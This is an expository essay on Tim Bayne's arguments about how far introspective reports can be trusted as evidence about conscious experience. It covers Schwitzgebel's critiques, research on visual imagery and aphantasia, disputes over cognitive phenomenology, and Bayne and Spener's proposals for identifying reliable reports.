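# Tim Bayne on how far introspection can be trusted as evidence about consciousness

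## What introspection is, and the case for trusting it

Introspection is the ordinary way of finding out about one's own mind. A person attends to a headache, a taste or a mood and judges what it is like. Much of what people tell doctors, psychologists and one another about their experiences is based on introspection. How good are these reports as evidence about the experiences they describe?

Tim Bayne, a philosopher of mind at Monash University, has taken up this question in two papers. He wrote the first, *Introspective Humility* (2010), with Maja Spener, a philosopher at the University of Birmingham who works mainly on introspection and its use in science. Spener later cited it in *Calibrating Introspection* (2015) for the view that rejecting introspection wholesale is not credible. Bayne wrote the second, *Introspective Insecurity* (2015), alone. It is mostly a reply to Eric Schwitzgebel,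 a philosopher who thinks that people make large and lasting mistakes about even the basic features of their current experience. Bayne writes that the paper "can be read as a defence of a kind of optimism", though he is also drawn to pessimism and finds the arguments for it powerful.

According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the first scientific psychologists, in the late nineteenth century, used introspection as their main method of observation and wrote guidelines for doing it rigorously. They then disagreed over whether there are thoughts with no sensory component. Each side could appeal only to its own introspection, so they couldn't settle the dispute, and psychologists gave up pure introspectionism in the 1920s. But researchers who study consciousness still rely on their subjects' introspective reports. Bayne points out that if introspection is unreliable, this threatens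 the study of consciousness too.

### Introspection and phenomenal states

Bayne uses "introspection" to mean a direct judgement about one's own current psychological state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) lists three conditions that nearly all philosophers accept: the judgement concerns a mind, it concerns the judge's own mind, and it concerns the present or the very recent past. Philosophers disagree more about whether the judgement must also be direct, as Bayne requires. On his definition, someone who sees her scowl in the mirror and concludes that she is angry has learned something about her current state, but she has not introspected. Neither has someone who infers from a brain scan that he is in pain. The judgement only has to be direct at the level of the person, and Bayne allows that the brain may do a good deal of inference to produce it.

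Bayne is concerned with phenomenal states, which are states there is something it is like to be in, such as feeling pain or tasting coffee. What it is like to be in a state is called its phenomenal character.

This is a narrower subject than self-knowledge in general, and some well-known evidence against introspection falls outside it. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in the 1970s that people know little about the causes of their own choices. In one study, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the position of stockings on display influenced which pair shoppers picked, but the shoppers gave other reasons and denied that position had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson nonetheless thought that people could know their current sensations with "near certainty". An optimist about introspection can accept all of this, because optimism is a claim about the character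 of experiences, not about the causes of experiences or of anything else.

### Singling out an experience and recognising it

Bayne distinguishes two kinds of access that introspection might give a person to her experiences. Discriminative access is the ability to single out an experience from the others she is having, so that she can attend to it and think "I wish that this would stop". Categorical access is the ability to recognise what kind of experience it is, such as an itch, perhaps of a certain strength and in a certain place.

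Bayne explains the difference with the example of a bird. A person can pick out something in the sky without recognising it as a bird; perhaps the most she can think is "that thing there". Similarly, she might pick out an experience without being able to say what sort it is. Adult humans have some of both kinds of access. Bayne suggests that young children and animals without language may have only the discriminative kind.

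In *Introspection Without Judgment*, Giustina also separates being aware of an experience from classifying it. She imagines a blindfolded person tasting papaya for the first time. This person cannot recognise the taste as papaya, though she might still classify it as fruity or sweet. If her taste buds had never worked until today, she would have no category of taste to put the experience under, but she could still attend to it. She could classify it as "not visual" if asked, but Giustina replies that she does not need to do so to be aware of it.

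The distinction may not be sharp. Seeing the bird as a single object requires the visual system to bind various features together, and Bayne concedes in a note that this binding may already be a minimal sort of categorising.

With the two kinds of access in hand, optimism and pessimism each come in a moderate and a radical grade:

| Position | Singling out an experience | Recognising its kind |
|---|---|---|
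| Moderate optimism | People can usually do it | No claim |
| Radical optimism | People can usually do it | People usually get it right |
| Moderate pessimism | No doubt raised | People often fail or err |
| Radical pessimism | People often fail | People often fail or err |

Pessimism also varies in scope. It is local if it covers only some kinds of experience, such as mental imagery, and global if it covers experience in general. A person could be a radical pessimist about imagery and an optimist about everything else.

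When Bayne writes "optimism" and "pessimism" without qualification, he means the moderate versions, which are compatible. People could nearly always be able to single out their experiences and still often misclassify them. So even a completely successful defence of moderate optimism would not refute moderate pessimism.

Moderate optimism would also do little for the credibility of reports. Giustina and Kriegel (2017), in *Fact-Introspection, Thing-Introspection, and Inner Awareness*, defend a much stronger optimism than Bayne's about awareness that involves no classifying. They argue that the usual evidence of unreliability does not count against such awareness, and that it may even be infallible. But they hold that nobody can put it into words directly. Someone who says that her hunger is mild has already applied the concepts of hunger and mildness. A verbal report therefore depends on categorical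 access, and moderate optimism includes no claim about that.

### The argument from what introspecting is like

Optimists rarely claim that people know everything about their experience or are never wrong about it. Often they do not argue for their view at all. Spener notes that even fierce sceptics tend not to deny that people know when they have a headache, mostly because denying it would conflict too much with common sense. She finds this unsatisfying because it is hard to weigh a bare intuition against a sceptic's reasons, and the intuition does not show which introspective judgements are good. Bayne thinks the literature does contain two arguments for optimism.

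The first, the phenomenological argument, begins from what it is like to introspect. In *Renewed Acquaintance*, Gertler (2012) asks readers to do everything short of suspending belief to avoid error, then pinch themselves and attend to the sensation. She reports that she finds it "nearly impossible to doubt" that her experience has the quality it seems to her to have. Her grasp of the feeling survives even when she sets aside background assumptions, including that a pinch caused it. She concludes that this grasp seems to come from the experience itself.

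Bayne recognises this and thinks many readers will too. He contrasts it with a friend pointing out that you are behaving angrily. You might believe on the friend's word that you feel angry, but that belief would be less secure than introspective judgements usually are, or at least seem to be. It would be odd to trust the friend's evidence about your feelings over your own.

The obvious objection is that this is circular, because an introspective impression of reliability cannot settle whether introspection is reliable. Bayne responds to the objection in two parts.

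Bayne first asks whether an act of introspection could carry information about its own quality, as vision seems to. When things look blurred or surrounded by fog, the experience itself gives the viewer a sign that she should not rely on it too heavily, and a clear, unobstructed view gives her a sign that she can. He sees no reason why introspection could not work similarly.

Bayne argues that such signs deserve some belief. People ordinarily trust perceptual testimony until it is shown to be wrong, and he thinks it is reasonable to extend the same rule to introspection, even if introspection is not a form of perception. He adds that it would be hard to see why humans had acquired a cognitive capacity that routinely misled them. So the sense of security gives some justification for optimism, as well as explaining why people find optimism attractive.

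It is less clear how much justification introspection provides, because the comparison with vision is weaker than it looks. A person can check what she sees through the fog by walking closer or asking someone else, and she has learned from many such checks that clear views are mostly reliable and blurred ones are not. Independent checks on introspection are much harder to find, so its justification depends more on the default rule. It is also unclear whether introspecting has a feel of its own, as seeing does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that both supporters and critics of the idea that introspection resembles perception broadly agree that there are no distinctive "introspective appearances". If that is right, what Gertler notices may just be her own confidence, which can have other sources. Bayne himself worries about Schwitzgebel's suggestion that people feel sure of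 their introspective judgements only because nobody ever scolds them for getting one wrong.

The pinch is also about as favourable a case as anyone could choose, because it combines a sharp sensation with full attention and great caution. That is enough for Gertler, who claims only that *some* introspective judgements are specially secure. She readily describes failures. In one, a blindfolded student in an initiation prank is told that a razor is about to cut his throat, and he cries out as if in pain when someone touches him with an icicle. In another, a person may be unable to tell the look of a hen with 48 speckles from the look of a hen with 47. Moderate optimism is a claim about what people can *typically* do, so the pinch supports it only if the same sense of security accompanies most experiences. Bayne grants that it may not, and that one could use the same kind of evidence to argue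 that people's access to large regions of experience is very poor.

### The argument from the notion of a phenomenal state

The second argument, which Bayne calls the conceptual argument, does not depend on anyone's sense of confidence. It goes roughly like this:

1. A phenomenal state is, by definition, one that there is something it is like *for the subject* to be in.
2. A state to which the subject had no epistemic access could make no difference to what it is like to be that subject.
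3. So a subject must have epistemic access to the character of any phenomenal state she is in.

The argument depends on what "epistemic access" means. If it means categorical access, Bayne thinks the argument has little to recommend it. Every experience falls under some category, but the creature having it need not know which, as the example of the papaya taster shows.

The argument is stronger if access means discriminative access. (Where Bayne turns to this reading, the published text has "categorization, rather than identification". "Categorization" must be a slip for "discrimination", since he has just dismissed categorisation and goes on to discuss discriminative access.) Bayne asks the reader to imagine phenomenal states inside the early stages of visual processing, in the modules that work out texture or keep colours looking constant under changing light. The person could not compare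 these states with her other experiences, attend to them, or think of one of them as "this". It seems wrong to call them *her* experiences, because they would be nothing to her. If they belonged to anything, they would belong to the module.

One objection concerns creatures that cannot introspect. Such a creature might use its conscious states to tell things in the world apart without being able to attend to the states themselves, and it would be implausible to conclude that it has no experiences. Bayne agrees and weakens the claim. He holds that a creature can have an experience without having discriminative access to it, but that once the creature acquires the capacity to introspect, it will be able to tell its experiences apart, at least in favourable conditions.

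This answers the objection but weakens the original argument, which relied on the idea that an experience would be nothing to its subject if the subject could not single it out. Once Bayne accepts that a creature without introspection can have experiences that are something to it, that idea no longer holds in general. An adult human might then also have a few experiences that are felt but that introspection cannot reach. Perhaps introspective capacities never leave such gaps, but that seems to be a fact about how minds happen to work, and it does not follow from the definition of a phenomenal state.

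The other objection concerns experiences at the margins of attention, like the unnoticed hum of a refrigerator or the background feel of a mood. Attending to the hum moves it to the centre of consciousness and so changes what it is like, which may make it impossible to single out the marginal experience as it was. Bayne replies that people can still, in a sense, discriminate such experiences from one another and from whatever they are attending to. Otherwise, he asks, what reason would anyone have for placing the hum at the margin of consciousness rather than outside it?

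That is a fair question about evidence, but a state could be conscious even if we had no reason to call it conscious. The reply also relies on a looser notion of discrimination than Bayne's original one, which involved directing attention to an experience. The glossary to his paper defines discrimination as a capacity to single out a state "attentively". Gertler avoids the difficulty because she never held that every experience is open to introspection. Her view would allow for a kind of experience that vanished whenever its owner tried to introspect it.

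Bayne thinks the phenomenological argument gives some reason to take moderate optimism seriously, but doesn't show that people have good access to every kind of experience. In his view, the conceptual argument gives some reason to think that creatures able to introspect can tell their experiences apart, but little reason to think that people can always classify them. Although he says neither argument "comes close to being decisive", he thinks they show that moderate optimism is more than a leftover from Descartes.

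## Schwitzgebel's case against introspection, and Bayne's replies

In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, Schwitzgebel (2007) claims that people make "gross, enduring mistakes" about their current experience even while reflecting calmly and carefully. Most philosophers who deny that introspection is infallible expect its mistakes to be small or brief, or to come from stress or illness. Schwitzgebel also counts it as a failure when introspection gives no answer, just as a secretary can be unreliable by neglecting his work as well as by botching it. He reprinted the paper, with changes, in his 2011 book *Perplexities of Consciousness*.

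Schwitzgebel wants to keep introspection because he thinks a full science of the mind needs it. He also grants that some judgements are hard to get wrong, such as the judgement that one is experiencing red while looking at a bright red object in good light. But he thinks Descartes had it backwards in treating our own experience as more certain than the outside world. He is quite sure that there are stacks of paper on his desk, but much less sure what his visual experience is like as he looks at them.

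According to Bayne, Schwitzgebel first tries to show that introspection is weak for particular kinds of experience, and then extends the result to experience in general. Schwitzgebel supports the first step with questions that people cannot answer, mismatches between people's reports and their perceptual abilities, and disagreements, such as whether conscious thought has a character of its own. Bayne sets aside an older argument that introspection is untrustworthy because nobody else can check it. That argument would show at most that people have no reason to trust introspection, whereas Schwitzgebel offers reasons to distrust it.

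### Questions people cannot answer

Schwitzgebel asks readers to attend to a current emotion, if necessary by recalling something that still annoys them. He asks whether the feeling has a location, whether it is entirely bodily or partly a matter of thought, and whether they can answer as easily as they could describe the shape and colour of their desk. He feels unsure, and he expects most readers to feel the same. Bayne calls this the argument from dumbfounding, and it relies only on the reader's own uncertainty, not on outside evidence.

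Bayne replies that the fault may lie in the categories people use. They have separate words for boredom, anxiety and irritation, and they assume that a separate feeling goes with each word. If the feelings overlap and blend, someone in a mixed state will hesitate over which word applies, even if she is perfectly well acquainted with the state through introspection.

This would explain why someone can't decide whether she is bored or irritated, but Schwitzgebel mostly asks whether the feeling has a place in the body or involves thought. Those questions would make sense even to someone who had no names for emotions. Bayne could say that "bodily" and "cognitive" are also poor categories for emotional experience, and perhaps they are, but he would need a separate argument for that.

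Schwitzgebel also describes a case in which the category is not much in doubt. His wife says he seems angry about having to do the dishes again. He honestly reflects and finds no anger. He says he is usually wrong in such situations, because she reads his face better than he introspects. Trusting her judgment over his own seems sensible here, although Bayne thought it would be very odd to trust a friend's evidence about one's feelings over one's own. An optimist could answer that the face shows an anger Schwitzgebel does not consciously feel. Schwitzgebel doubts that every such mistake can be explained this way, though he offers no independent way to check.

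Bayne finds visual imagery harder to deal with. In *How Well Do We Know Our Own Conscious Experience?*, Schwitzgebel (2002) asked readers to form an image and answer questions about it. In the version Bayne quotes, they picture the front of their house. Schwitzgebel asks whether they can keep the chimney vivid while they picture the front door and, if the image fades towards the edges, whether it loses colour before shape. He also asks whether every part of the image had a colour before they thought about colour and, if not, what that was like.

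Bayne does not think his reply about emotion works here, because Schwitzgebel is not assuming that mental images are like pictures or that they are always detailed. In *Galton's Other Folly*, a chapter of the 2011 book, Schwitzgebel considers whether his questions are unfair. He says it would be perverse to insist on knowing how many stripes an imagined tiger has, since the image may not settle the number. But he thinks it is fair to ask whether the image settles it, because that question is about how detailed the image is.

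Bayne borrows a different reply from the philosopher Jakob Hohwy, who argues that what people picture depends on why they are picturing it. Someone thinking of repairing the house will imagine it differently from someone wondering how it looks to the postman, and without any purpose the image drifts. Hohwy concludes that people may be accurately reporting imagery that really does vary. Bayne adds that this variation may be why people find their imagery so hard to describe.

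Schwitzgebel could accept nearly all of this. He himself complains that his experiences are "swift, shy, changeable", and treats this as a reason they are hard to know. Explaining why introspection has trouble with imagery does not show that it is reliable there. Hohwy's point better explains why reports differ from one occasion to the next than why a person can't say what her image is like while she is having it. Bayne calls the imagery questions "one of the most significant challenges to optimism", and concludes that Schwitzgebel's arguments go some way towards justifying local pessimism, particularly about imagery.

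### The playing card

When Schwitzgebel asks people how much of their visual field is clear at any one moment, most say that a fairly wide area is, perhaps thirty degrees or a square foot of desk. He then describes a demonstration that the philosopher Daniel Dennett popularised. A person draws a card from a deck without looking at it, fixes their eyes on a point straight ahead, holds the card at arm's length just outside their field of view, and moves it slowly towards the centre. Most people are surprised by how close to the centre they have to bring the card before they can tell its colour, suit and value. Human vision is precise only within about one or two degrees of the centre, roughly the width of a thumbnail at arm's length.

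So people overestimate what they can see but, as Schwitzgebel points out, it doesn't follow that they are wrong about their experience. The brain might use memory and expectation to fill in the outer parts of the visual field, making experience sharp all over even though much of the detail doesn't come from the eyes. People would then be right about what their experience is like and wrong only about its source.

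Schwitzgebel thinks they are wrong about the experience, and that the mistake comes from looking directly at each object they check. When someone wonders whether the stapler on her desk looks clear, she looks at it, and it does. She checks the pen the same way and concludes that everything on the desk is clear at once. To avoid this, he suggests letting the eyes wander over a book cover while attending to the parts one is not looking at. Most of the people he has talked to who try such exercises eventually say that clarity drops off within a few degrees of the centre of vision, and that they had been mistaken.

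Bayne agrees that they were mistaken, but he denies that this casts doubt on introspection in general. He distinguishes two kinds of judgement:

- A **direct** introspective judgement is about the experience a person is having now, and she bases it on a single act of attention.
- An **indirect** introspective judgement is about what her experience is like in general, and she does not base it on any single act of attention.

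"I see thirty degrees of my surroundings in sharp detail" is an indirect judgement, a belief that someone has built up over time. When people judge directly during the experiment, they say that they lack a sharp experience of the card, which agrees with their failure to identify it. These direct judgements are also the reason for preferring Schwitzgebel's explanation to the idea that the brain fills in the detail. The experiment therefore relies on direct introspection to correct a general belief about vision.

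How much this helps depends on whether the original mistake was indirect. Schwitzgebel stresses that people make it while patiently considering their visual experience as it occurs. Someone who looks at her desk and says that all of it is clear to her *now* is talking about her current experience, as in a direct judgement, but she has reached her answer through a series of glances, as in an indirect one. Bayne's definitions do not settle which kind of judgement she is making. He adds that indirect judgements are not really introspection at all, which would mean the mistake does not count against introspection. But psychologists probably collect many reports that people reach in this way, perhaps without knowing it, and those reports would not count as introspection either.

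Schwitzgebel also argues that his case against introspection holds even if he is wrong about vision. If visual experience really is sharp all over, then the people who changed their minds after his exercises are mistaken, and introspection has still misled them. Bayne can answer that the case supports direct introspection as long as the later judgement was both direct and correct. Schwitzgebel says that people "really do discover" the truth through more careful introspection. He can use careful introspection to correct the careless kind without contradicting himself, but doing so fits awkwardly with his claim that people go badly wrong even when they reflect with care.

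### When reports match what people can do

Bayne then argues that if a mismatch between reports and perceptual abilities counts against the reports, a match should count in their favour. He thinks a great many reports do match. For example, someone who says a tomato looks red to her can usually pick it out from green ones.

A match between people's reports and their perceptual abilities may be weaker evidence than Bayne suggests. Schwitzgebel suspects that people often work out what their experience must be like from what they know about the world. He knows his burrito has cheese in it, so he says it tastes "cheesy", without any clear idea of what this involves. Reports produced this way would match people's perceptual abilities almost automatically, whether or not anyone had introspected well.

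Imagery is a better test because the person has no object in front of her that could give her the answer. In the 1870s the scientist Francis Galton had several hundred men and boys picture their breakfast tables. Some said the image was as clear as the real scene, and others said they had no images at all. If both groups were right, they should differ greatly in how well they do on tasks that use imagery. Psychologists have looked for such differences mostly with the Vividness of Visual Imagery Questionnaire, in which people form 16 images and rate how vivid each one is. Schwitzgebel goes through decades of this research in *Galton's Other Folly*. A 1995 review of the research found no relationship between people's scores and their ability to rotate shapes mentally, and only a patchy relationship with visual memory. Schwitzgebel concludes that the differences in people's reports generally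 do not reflect differences in their imagery. Bayne accepts that Schwitzgebel makes a plausible case that the link between people's reports and their performance on these tasks is weak.

Newer studies have mixed results. *Artificial Phantasia* (2025) gives Schwitzgebel some support. Among 100 people, questionnaire scores did not predict performance on a task designed to measure imagery (r = −0.17, p = 0.094). But the most advanced language models also did well on this task, so people may be able to solve it without picturing anything. If so, the result is weak evidence about the accuracy of their reports.

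Monzel, Scholz and colleagues (2025), in *Why indecisive trials matter*, used a task that involves less reasoning. They showed a red pattern to one eye and a blue pattern to the other. People often see one pattern dominate, and imagining a pattern beforehand makes it more likely to win. The 111 participants, including 38 with aphantasia (little or no visual imagery), imagined one of the patterns for six seconds before each trial. Those whose imagined pattern won more often tended to report more vivid imagery, but how often it won accounted for only 5.6 per cent of the variation in questionnaire scores. The figure rose to 9.3 per cent when the researchers counted each mixed result as half a win instead of discarding it.

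When Monzel and colleagues pooled earlier studies, they found a correlation of 0.29, or 0.23 without the most influential study. Bouyer and colleagues, who had assembled those studies, doubt that the link is robust. The optimist can say that the reports carry a little information. The correlation may also be weak partly because the task based each person's score on about 32 trials.

Reports of having *no* imagery seem somewhat more trustworthy. *Propositional Thought Is Sufficient for Imaginal Extinction* found that people with aphantasia showed less of this priming effect than two comparison groups. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026) reviews a study in which Chang and colleagues could tell from activity in the primary visual cortex what people with aphantasia were trying to imagine. The activity did not resemble the activity involved in seeing, which counts against the idea that they might have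 images and fail to notice them. When the researchers tested whether patterns carried over between seeing and imagining, accuracy was 43.9 per cent for the comparison group. For people with aphantasia it was 26.2 per cent, which the researchers could not distinguish from chance. This fits the reports of people with aphantasia but does not prove them right.

Rating one image also differs from rating one's imagery in general. Vanbuckhave, Eikner and colleagues (2026), in *Pupil Size Reflects Trial‐Level Variability in Imagery Vividness During Immersive Storytelling*, ran three experiments with 115 people, who read, heard or made up bright and dark scenes. Pupils widen in the dark, and they can also widen slightly when someone imagines darkness. This effect was larger for scenes that participants rated as more vivid, but it had no convincing relationship to their scores on general imagery questionnaires.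 The effect was small, and in each experiment at least a third of the participants did not show it on average. Pearson, Rademaker and Tong (2011), in *Evaluating the Mind’s Eye*, had found something similar when they showed a different pattern to each eye. The more vivid a person rated their image of a pattern on a given trial, the more likely they were to see that pattern dominate.

This fits Bayne's distinction only roughly. Ratings of single scenes could count as direct judgements and questionnaires as indirect ones, but the vividness questionnaire also has people form particular images and rate them. Another possibility, which Schwitzgebel also considers, is that people use the scale differently. One person's "moderately vivid" may be another's "very vivid", which would make comparisons between people unreliable, but not comparisons between one person's own images. If so, people may know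 their imagery better than the questionnaire research suggests.

### From the hard cases to introspection in general

Even if introspection does badly on imagery, and on some questions about emotion and vision, it may not do badly in general. People easily recognise a sharp pain or the red of a tomato in good light. Schwitzgebel admits this, but says that using only such cases "rigs the game". Bayne agrees, but replies that using only hard cases rigs it too. He thinks nobody can say how widely introspection is unreliable without some account of why some cases are hard and others easy.

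Schwitzgebel thinks it is arbitrary to count reports of pain and colour as introspection while excluding reports about the clarity of the visual field. People make both kinds of report confidently, and he knows of nobody who sees an obvious difference in how they arrive at the two. If a single process produces both, its failures are some reason to worry about its apparent successes. But a single process can be good at one task and bad at another. With the same eyes, for example, we can easily read a card at the centre of vision but not a few degrees to the side.

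Schwitzgebel goes further in a later response to critics, *Reply to Kriegel, Smithies, and Spener* (2013). He says that so many judgements he once thought secure have turned out false that he has to ask of his judgements about red and pain, "why not these, too?" He can offer no positive reason to trust them, only a conviction that he can't shake. He admits that he wavers over how sceptical to be, and he calls Bayne and Spener's 2010 attempt to work out when introspection is reliable "promising". By this point he and Bayne disagree more about what to assume in the meantime than about what to do next.

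In a note, Bayne mentions another reading, on which Schwitzgebel doesn't need to generalise. Schwitzgebel's three arguments concern different areas of experience, and together they might cover enough of it to justify a fairly global pessimism. Bayne calls this less promising, both as a reading and as an argument, but he doesn't say why, and his judgement is too quick as it stands. Schwitzgebel does speak of a "generalization", which favours Bayne's reading, but he bases it on emotion, vision and thought, and adds his earlier work on hearing and imagery. These five areas make up a large part of waking experience.

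Bayne could have defended his dismissal with his own replies. If Schwitzgebel does not generalise, each of his arguments has to establish everything he wants to say about its area, and they don't. The card, for example, shows that people misjudge how much of the visual field is clear, but not that they misjudge the colour of what they are looking at. Finding a serious mistake in every area of experience would still not tell us how people do on the other questions in those areas.

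But the mistakes have something in common. People seem to judge fairly well what they are seeing or picturing, and much less well how the experience is structured, such as how detailed it is, where it is located, or what happens at its edges. If so, pessimism about questions of structure could extend to nearly every kind of experience. Bayne's local pessimism would then be wrong to distinguish between kinds of experience rather than types of question.

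## Bayne and Spener's middle position: disagreement, and which reports to trust

Schwitzgebel's remaining argument starts from disagreement, and Bayne thinks it is perhaps the strongest case for pessimism. When two careful people introspect and give opposite answers, at least one of them seems to be wrong about her own experience. Bayne and Spener had already taken up this problem in *Introspective Humility*. According to Mölder (2020), in *What Kinds of Disagreement Are Introspective Disputes?*, they give an introspective dispute this form:

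- Person A says that p, on the basis of introspection.
- Person B says that not-p, on the basis of introspection.

Here p is a claim about what some kind of experience is like. In Mölder's example, two people look at an apple tree. One says she experiences it *as an apple tree*. The other says he experiences only a green thing with a certain shape, and then thinks of it as an apple tree. Each is making a claim about visual experience in general, and assumes that the other's experience is much the same. Philosophers have long argued over questions like this, and sceptics say that a reliable method would have settled them.

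### Four explanations of a dispute

In a blog post, *Cognitive Phenomenology*, the philosopher Elijah Chudnoff lists the four explanations that Bayne and Spener distinguish:

1. The two people have different experiences.
2. They use some words differently, such as "phenomenal state".
3. They hold different background theories, which bias how they assess what they find.
4. Introspection is not enough to settle the question. Bayne and Spener call this an operational constraint.

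If two people's reports conflict because their experiences differ, both can be right. If they use words differently, they may not disagree about what the experience is like. Bias is more of a problem for introspection than either of these. One of Bayne and Spener's examples, as Mölder reports it, is the question of whether people are conscious of much beyond what they are attending to. The stricter someone's standard for what counts as conscious, the more likely they are to answer no.

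Chudnoff explains operational constraints with the example of an opaque box. Al and Beth have different guesses about what is inside, but they can only look at the outside. If they failed to agree, nobody would be surprised or conclude that they had bad eyesight, since people can't see into opaque boxes.

Chudnoff thinks something similar probably explains much of why philosophers disagree about conscious thought. A person can tell by introspecting that she is thinking about dinner and that this thought feels different from her hunger. But philosophers disagree about whether some thoughts involve phenomenal states that no purely sensory state would be enough to produce. That is a general claim about what is possible and what explains what, which people don't usually learn by introspecting. Introspection can still provide premises for their arguments. For example, philosophers tend to agree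 that hearing "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs" as a list feels different from hearing it as a meaningful sentence. They can then argue about what explains the difference.

The box case differs from a real introspective dispute because Al and Beth know they are guessing, whereas A and B both believe they found the answer by introspecting. If nobody could have found it that way, both are mistaken about where their judgements came from. An optimist can accept this, since optimism is not a claim about the causes of people's judgements. But it means that someone can sincerely say "I know this by introspection" and be wrong about that, even if she is right about her experience.

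### Does thought have a character of its own?

The dispute Chudnoff discusses is about whether thought has cognitive phenomenology, a phenomenal character beyond any imagery, inner speech or sensation. Bayne calls people who believe in it liberals and people who deny it conservatives. Conservatives usually agree that there is something it is like to think, but attribute this to the words and images that accompany the thought. One side can seem to be making a very large mistake, since either conservatives are missing a kind of experience they have all the time or liberals are reporting one they never have.

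Bayne doubts that liberals and conservatives are each right about their own experience and have just generalised too quickly to other people. First, this would mean that some people have a whole non-sensory kind of experience that others lack. That is a more fundamental difference than the surprising ones we know of, such as synaesthesia, in which a person may see colours when she hears sounds. Second, if liberals and conservatives differed this much, we would expect other differences in how they think and behave, and these don't appear to exist.

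Mölder attributes an opposing view to the philosopher Sasha Fink. Fink argues that experience does vary between people, as synaesthesia and differences in colour perception show, and that this variation causes some introspective disputes. In those cases both people can be right, so Fink concludes that they do not really disagree.

Mölder replies that this variation would have to match the two sides of the dispute, with each philosopher's experience staying the same over time and differing systematically from that of opponents. He knows of no evidence for this. He also finds it plausible that people differ in specific ways, such as how frustration relates to anger, but not in the basic features of experience.

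Bayne's point about behaviour is weaker than Mölder's. People with aphantasia say they have little or no visual imagery, which would be a large difference in experience. Yet according to Phillips's *Aphantasia reimagined*, they perform normally on tasks that seem to require imagery. So two groups might have quite different experiences without any obvious difference in what they can do. But nobody has given much reason to think that liberals and conservatives are such groups.

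Bayne prefers to explain the dispute as a difference in how the two sides use words. Liberals may be willing to call a state "phenomenal" even if it is quite unlike a sensation, and conservatives may not. They would then disagree about how to describe thinking, but not about what they find when they introspect. Philosophers already use "what it is like" in several senses, so it would be no surprise if they often disagreed. Bayne says the dispute "might turn out to be largely verbal", and that the proposal needs much more defence than he gives it.

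Mölder objects that philosophers take special care to say what they mean. If the dispute were merely verbal, they would probably have noticed by now, and it should have ended soon afterwards. He adds that anyone who calls the dispute verbal has to show that people disagree *because* they are using a word in different senses, not just that the word has several senses.

Mölder thinks the argument over whether Pluto is a planet is a better comparison. People can understand one another and still disagree for a long time about how best to use the word "planet". He points out that Bayne and Spener's own evidence fits this comparison, because the two sides in the dispute about thought know that they use the terms differently.

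This helps Bayne more than it hurts him. He only needs to show that the two sides don't disagree about what introspection reveals, and his point would hold whether they are openly arguing about how to use "phenomenal" or misunderstanding each other.

Mölder thinks that most introspective disputes are between theories. Bayne and Spener suggested that a person's theories influence her introspective judgements. For example, people who think consciousness is reducible to something else tend to deny cognitive phenomenology, while those who think it isn't tend to accept it. Bayne and Spener call such suggestions "highly speculative", and Mölder complains that they give no evidence that theories change the judgements. For his own argument, he thinks it is enough that the disputes are full of theory and that introspection plays only a small part in them. If so, he concludes, their persistence is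 not a good argument that introspection is unreliable.

This defence has a drawback. If philosophers' introspective claims are so mixed up with theory that it is hard to separate the two, then introspection does little to settle the questions they are asking. *Naive Introspection in the Philosophy of Perception* draws a useful distinction between the reliability of introspective access and the reliability of an introspective method. People could have good access to their thoughts even if asking philosophers to introspect were a poor method of finding out whether cognitive phenomenology exists.

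In a note, Bayne considers the related objection that researchers who use introspection need people to agree about what it reveals, and that confusion over words can prevent this as surely as error can. He calls this "a fair challenge", but thinks that if the dispute about thought is about words, philosophers have a good chance of resolving it. Mölder's point about how long the dispute has already lasted is a reason to be less hopeful.

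Bayne suspects that some disputes, such as the one over how rich visual imagery is, involve introspective errors. But he thinks such disputes stand out because people agree about most of their experience, and that the best explanations of this agreement will involve introspection being trustworthy. Sometimes, though, people agree because they share a mistake. Bayne himself thinks most people are wrong about how much of their visual field is clear.

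### Scaffolded and freestanding judgements

Neither agreement nor disagreement is a very good guide to which reports to trust. Bayne and Spener also looked for a feature of the judgements themselves that might explain why some are more secure than others.

Suppose someone looks at a red tomato and judges that she is having an experience of a red tomato. She is also ready to judge that there is a red tomato in front of her. Bayne and Spener call her introspective judgement scaffolded, because she is ready to make a similar judgement about the world. If she only *imagines* a red tomato, she isn't ready to judge that there is one in front of her, so they call her judgement about her imagery freestanding.

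Bayne notes that many of the least secure introspective judgements seem to be freestanding. He suggests that this is because someone making a scaffolded judgement can use everything she would use to make a freestanding one, and can also calibrate it against what she is ready to say about the world. Beliefs that come from several independent sources are usually more secure than beliefs from only one.

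The sources may not be independent here, because the woman's judgements about the tomato and about her experience both depend on the same act of seeing. If she misperceives the tomato as red, she will judge both that it is red and that it looks red to her. The error doesn't affect the introspective judgement, which is only about how the tomato looks to her. But the agreement between the two judgements suggests that she may be basing one on the other. This could make her very reliable about what she seems to see, though not because she has checked one source against another.

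Scaffolding also fails to explain some of our most secure judgements. Someone can judge that she has a headache without being ready to judge that anything is wrong with her head. People also seem to know when they are thinking about dinner, even if nothing in front of them matches the thought.

In a commentary on Bayne's 2015 paper, Maximilian Engel took him to be committed to the view that only scaffolded judgements are trustworthy. Bayne denies this in *Introspection and Intuition*. He says only that scaffolded judgements have a kind of first-person warrant that freestanding ones tend to lack. Headaches are therefore not a counterexample to his view, but something other than scaffolding must explain why people are so good at knowing when they have one. Bayne had already said that scaffolding was at best "only a very small part of a much larger account".

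Engel wanted to apply the distinction to philosophical intuitions too, such as the judgement that a person in a story doesn't *know* something. He thought the rules people learn for using the concept of knowledge could scaffold such judgements. Bayne replies that this is a different kind of support, because an intuition about knowledge is already a judgement about the world and there is no further such judgement to scaffold it.

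He also thinks that groups with different intuitions about knowledge may have different concepts, which each group applies correctly. By contrast, he thinks most introspective disagreements are factual, and he is inclined to accept that in many of them a significant number of people are mistaken. This is a little surprising, because he suggests that the dispute about thought is largely verbal. He can treat that dispute as an exception, but it is Schwitzgebel's main example.

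### Can introspection be calibrated?

Calibrating introspection means finding out what it is accurate about and under what conditions. This is hard because nobody else can look into a person's mind to check. In *Calibrating Introspection*, Spener suggests looking at what people can do. She argues that we can rationally trust introspective judgements when doing so helps explain why someone has a certain ability. She developed the idea further in a 2024 book.

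A birdwatcher turns the focus wheel on her binoculars until things stop looking fuzzy. Spener thinks she can do this partly because she knows how things look to her. Someone ordering a pizza can choose the right size partly because he knows how hungry he feels. A person with too many errands and too little time can make herself slow down and plan properly because she notices that her thoughts are racing. Spener calls such abilities introspection-reliant. They don't have to involve introspection every time; a regular customer, for instance, may just order what he always orders.

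If Spener is right, people get more feedback on their introspective judgements than Schwitzgebel allows. Someone who keeps misjudging his hunger will keep ordering the wrong amount of food, and he can learn from this.

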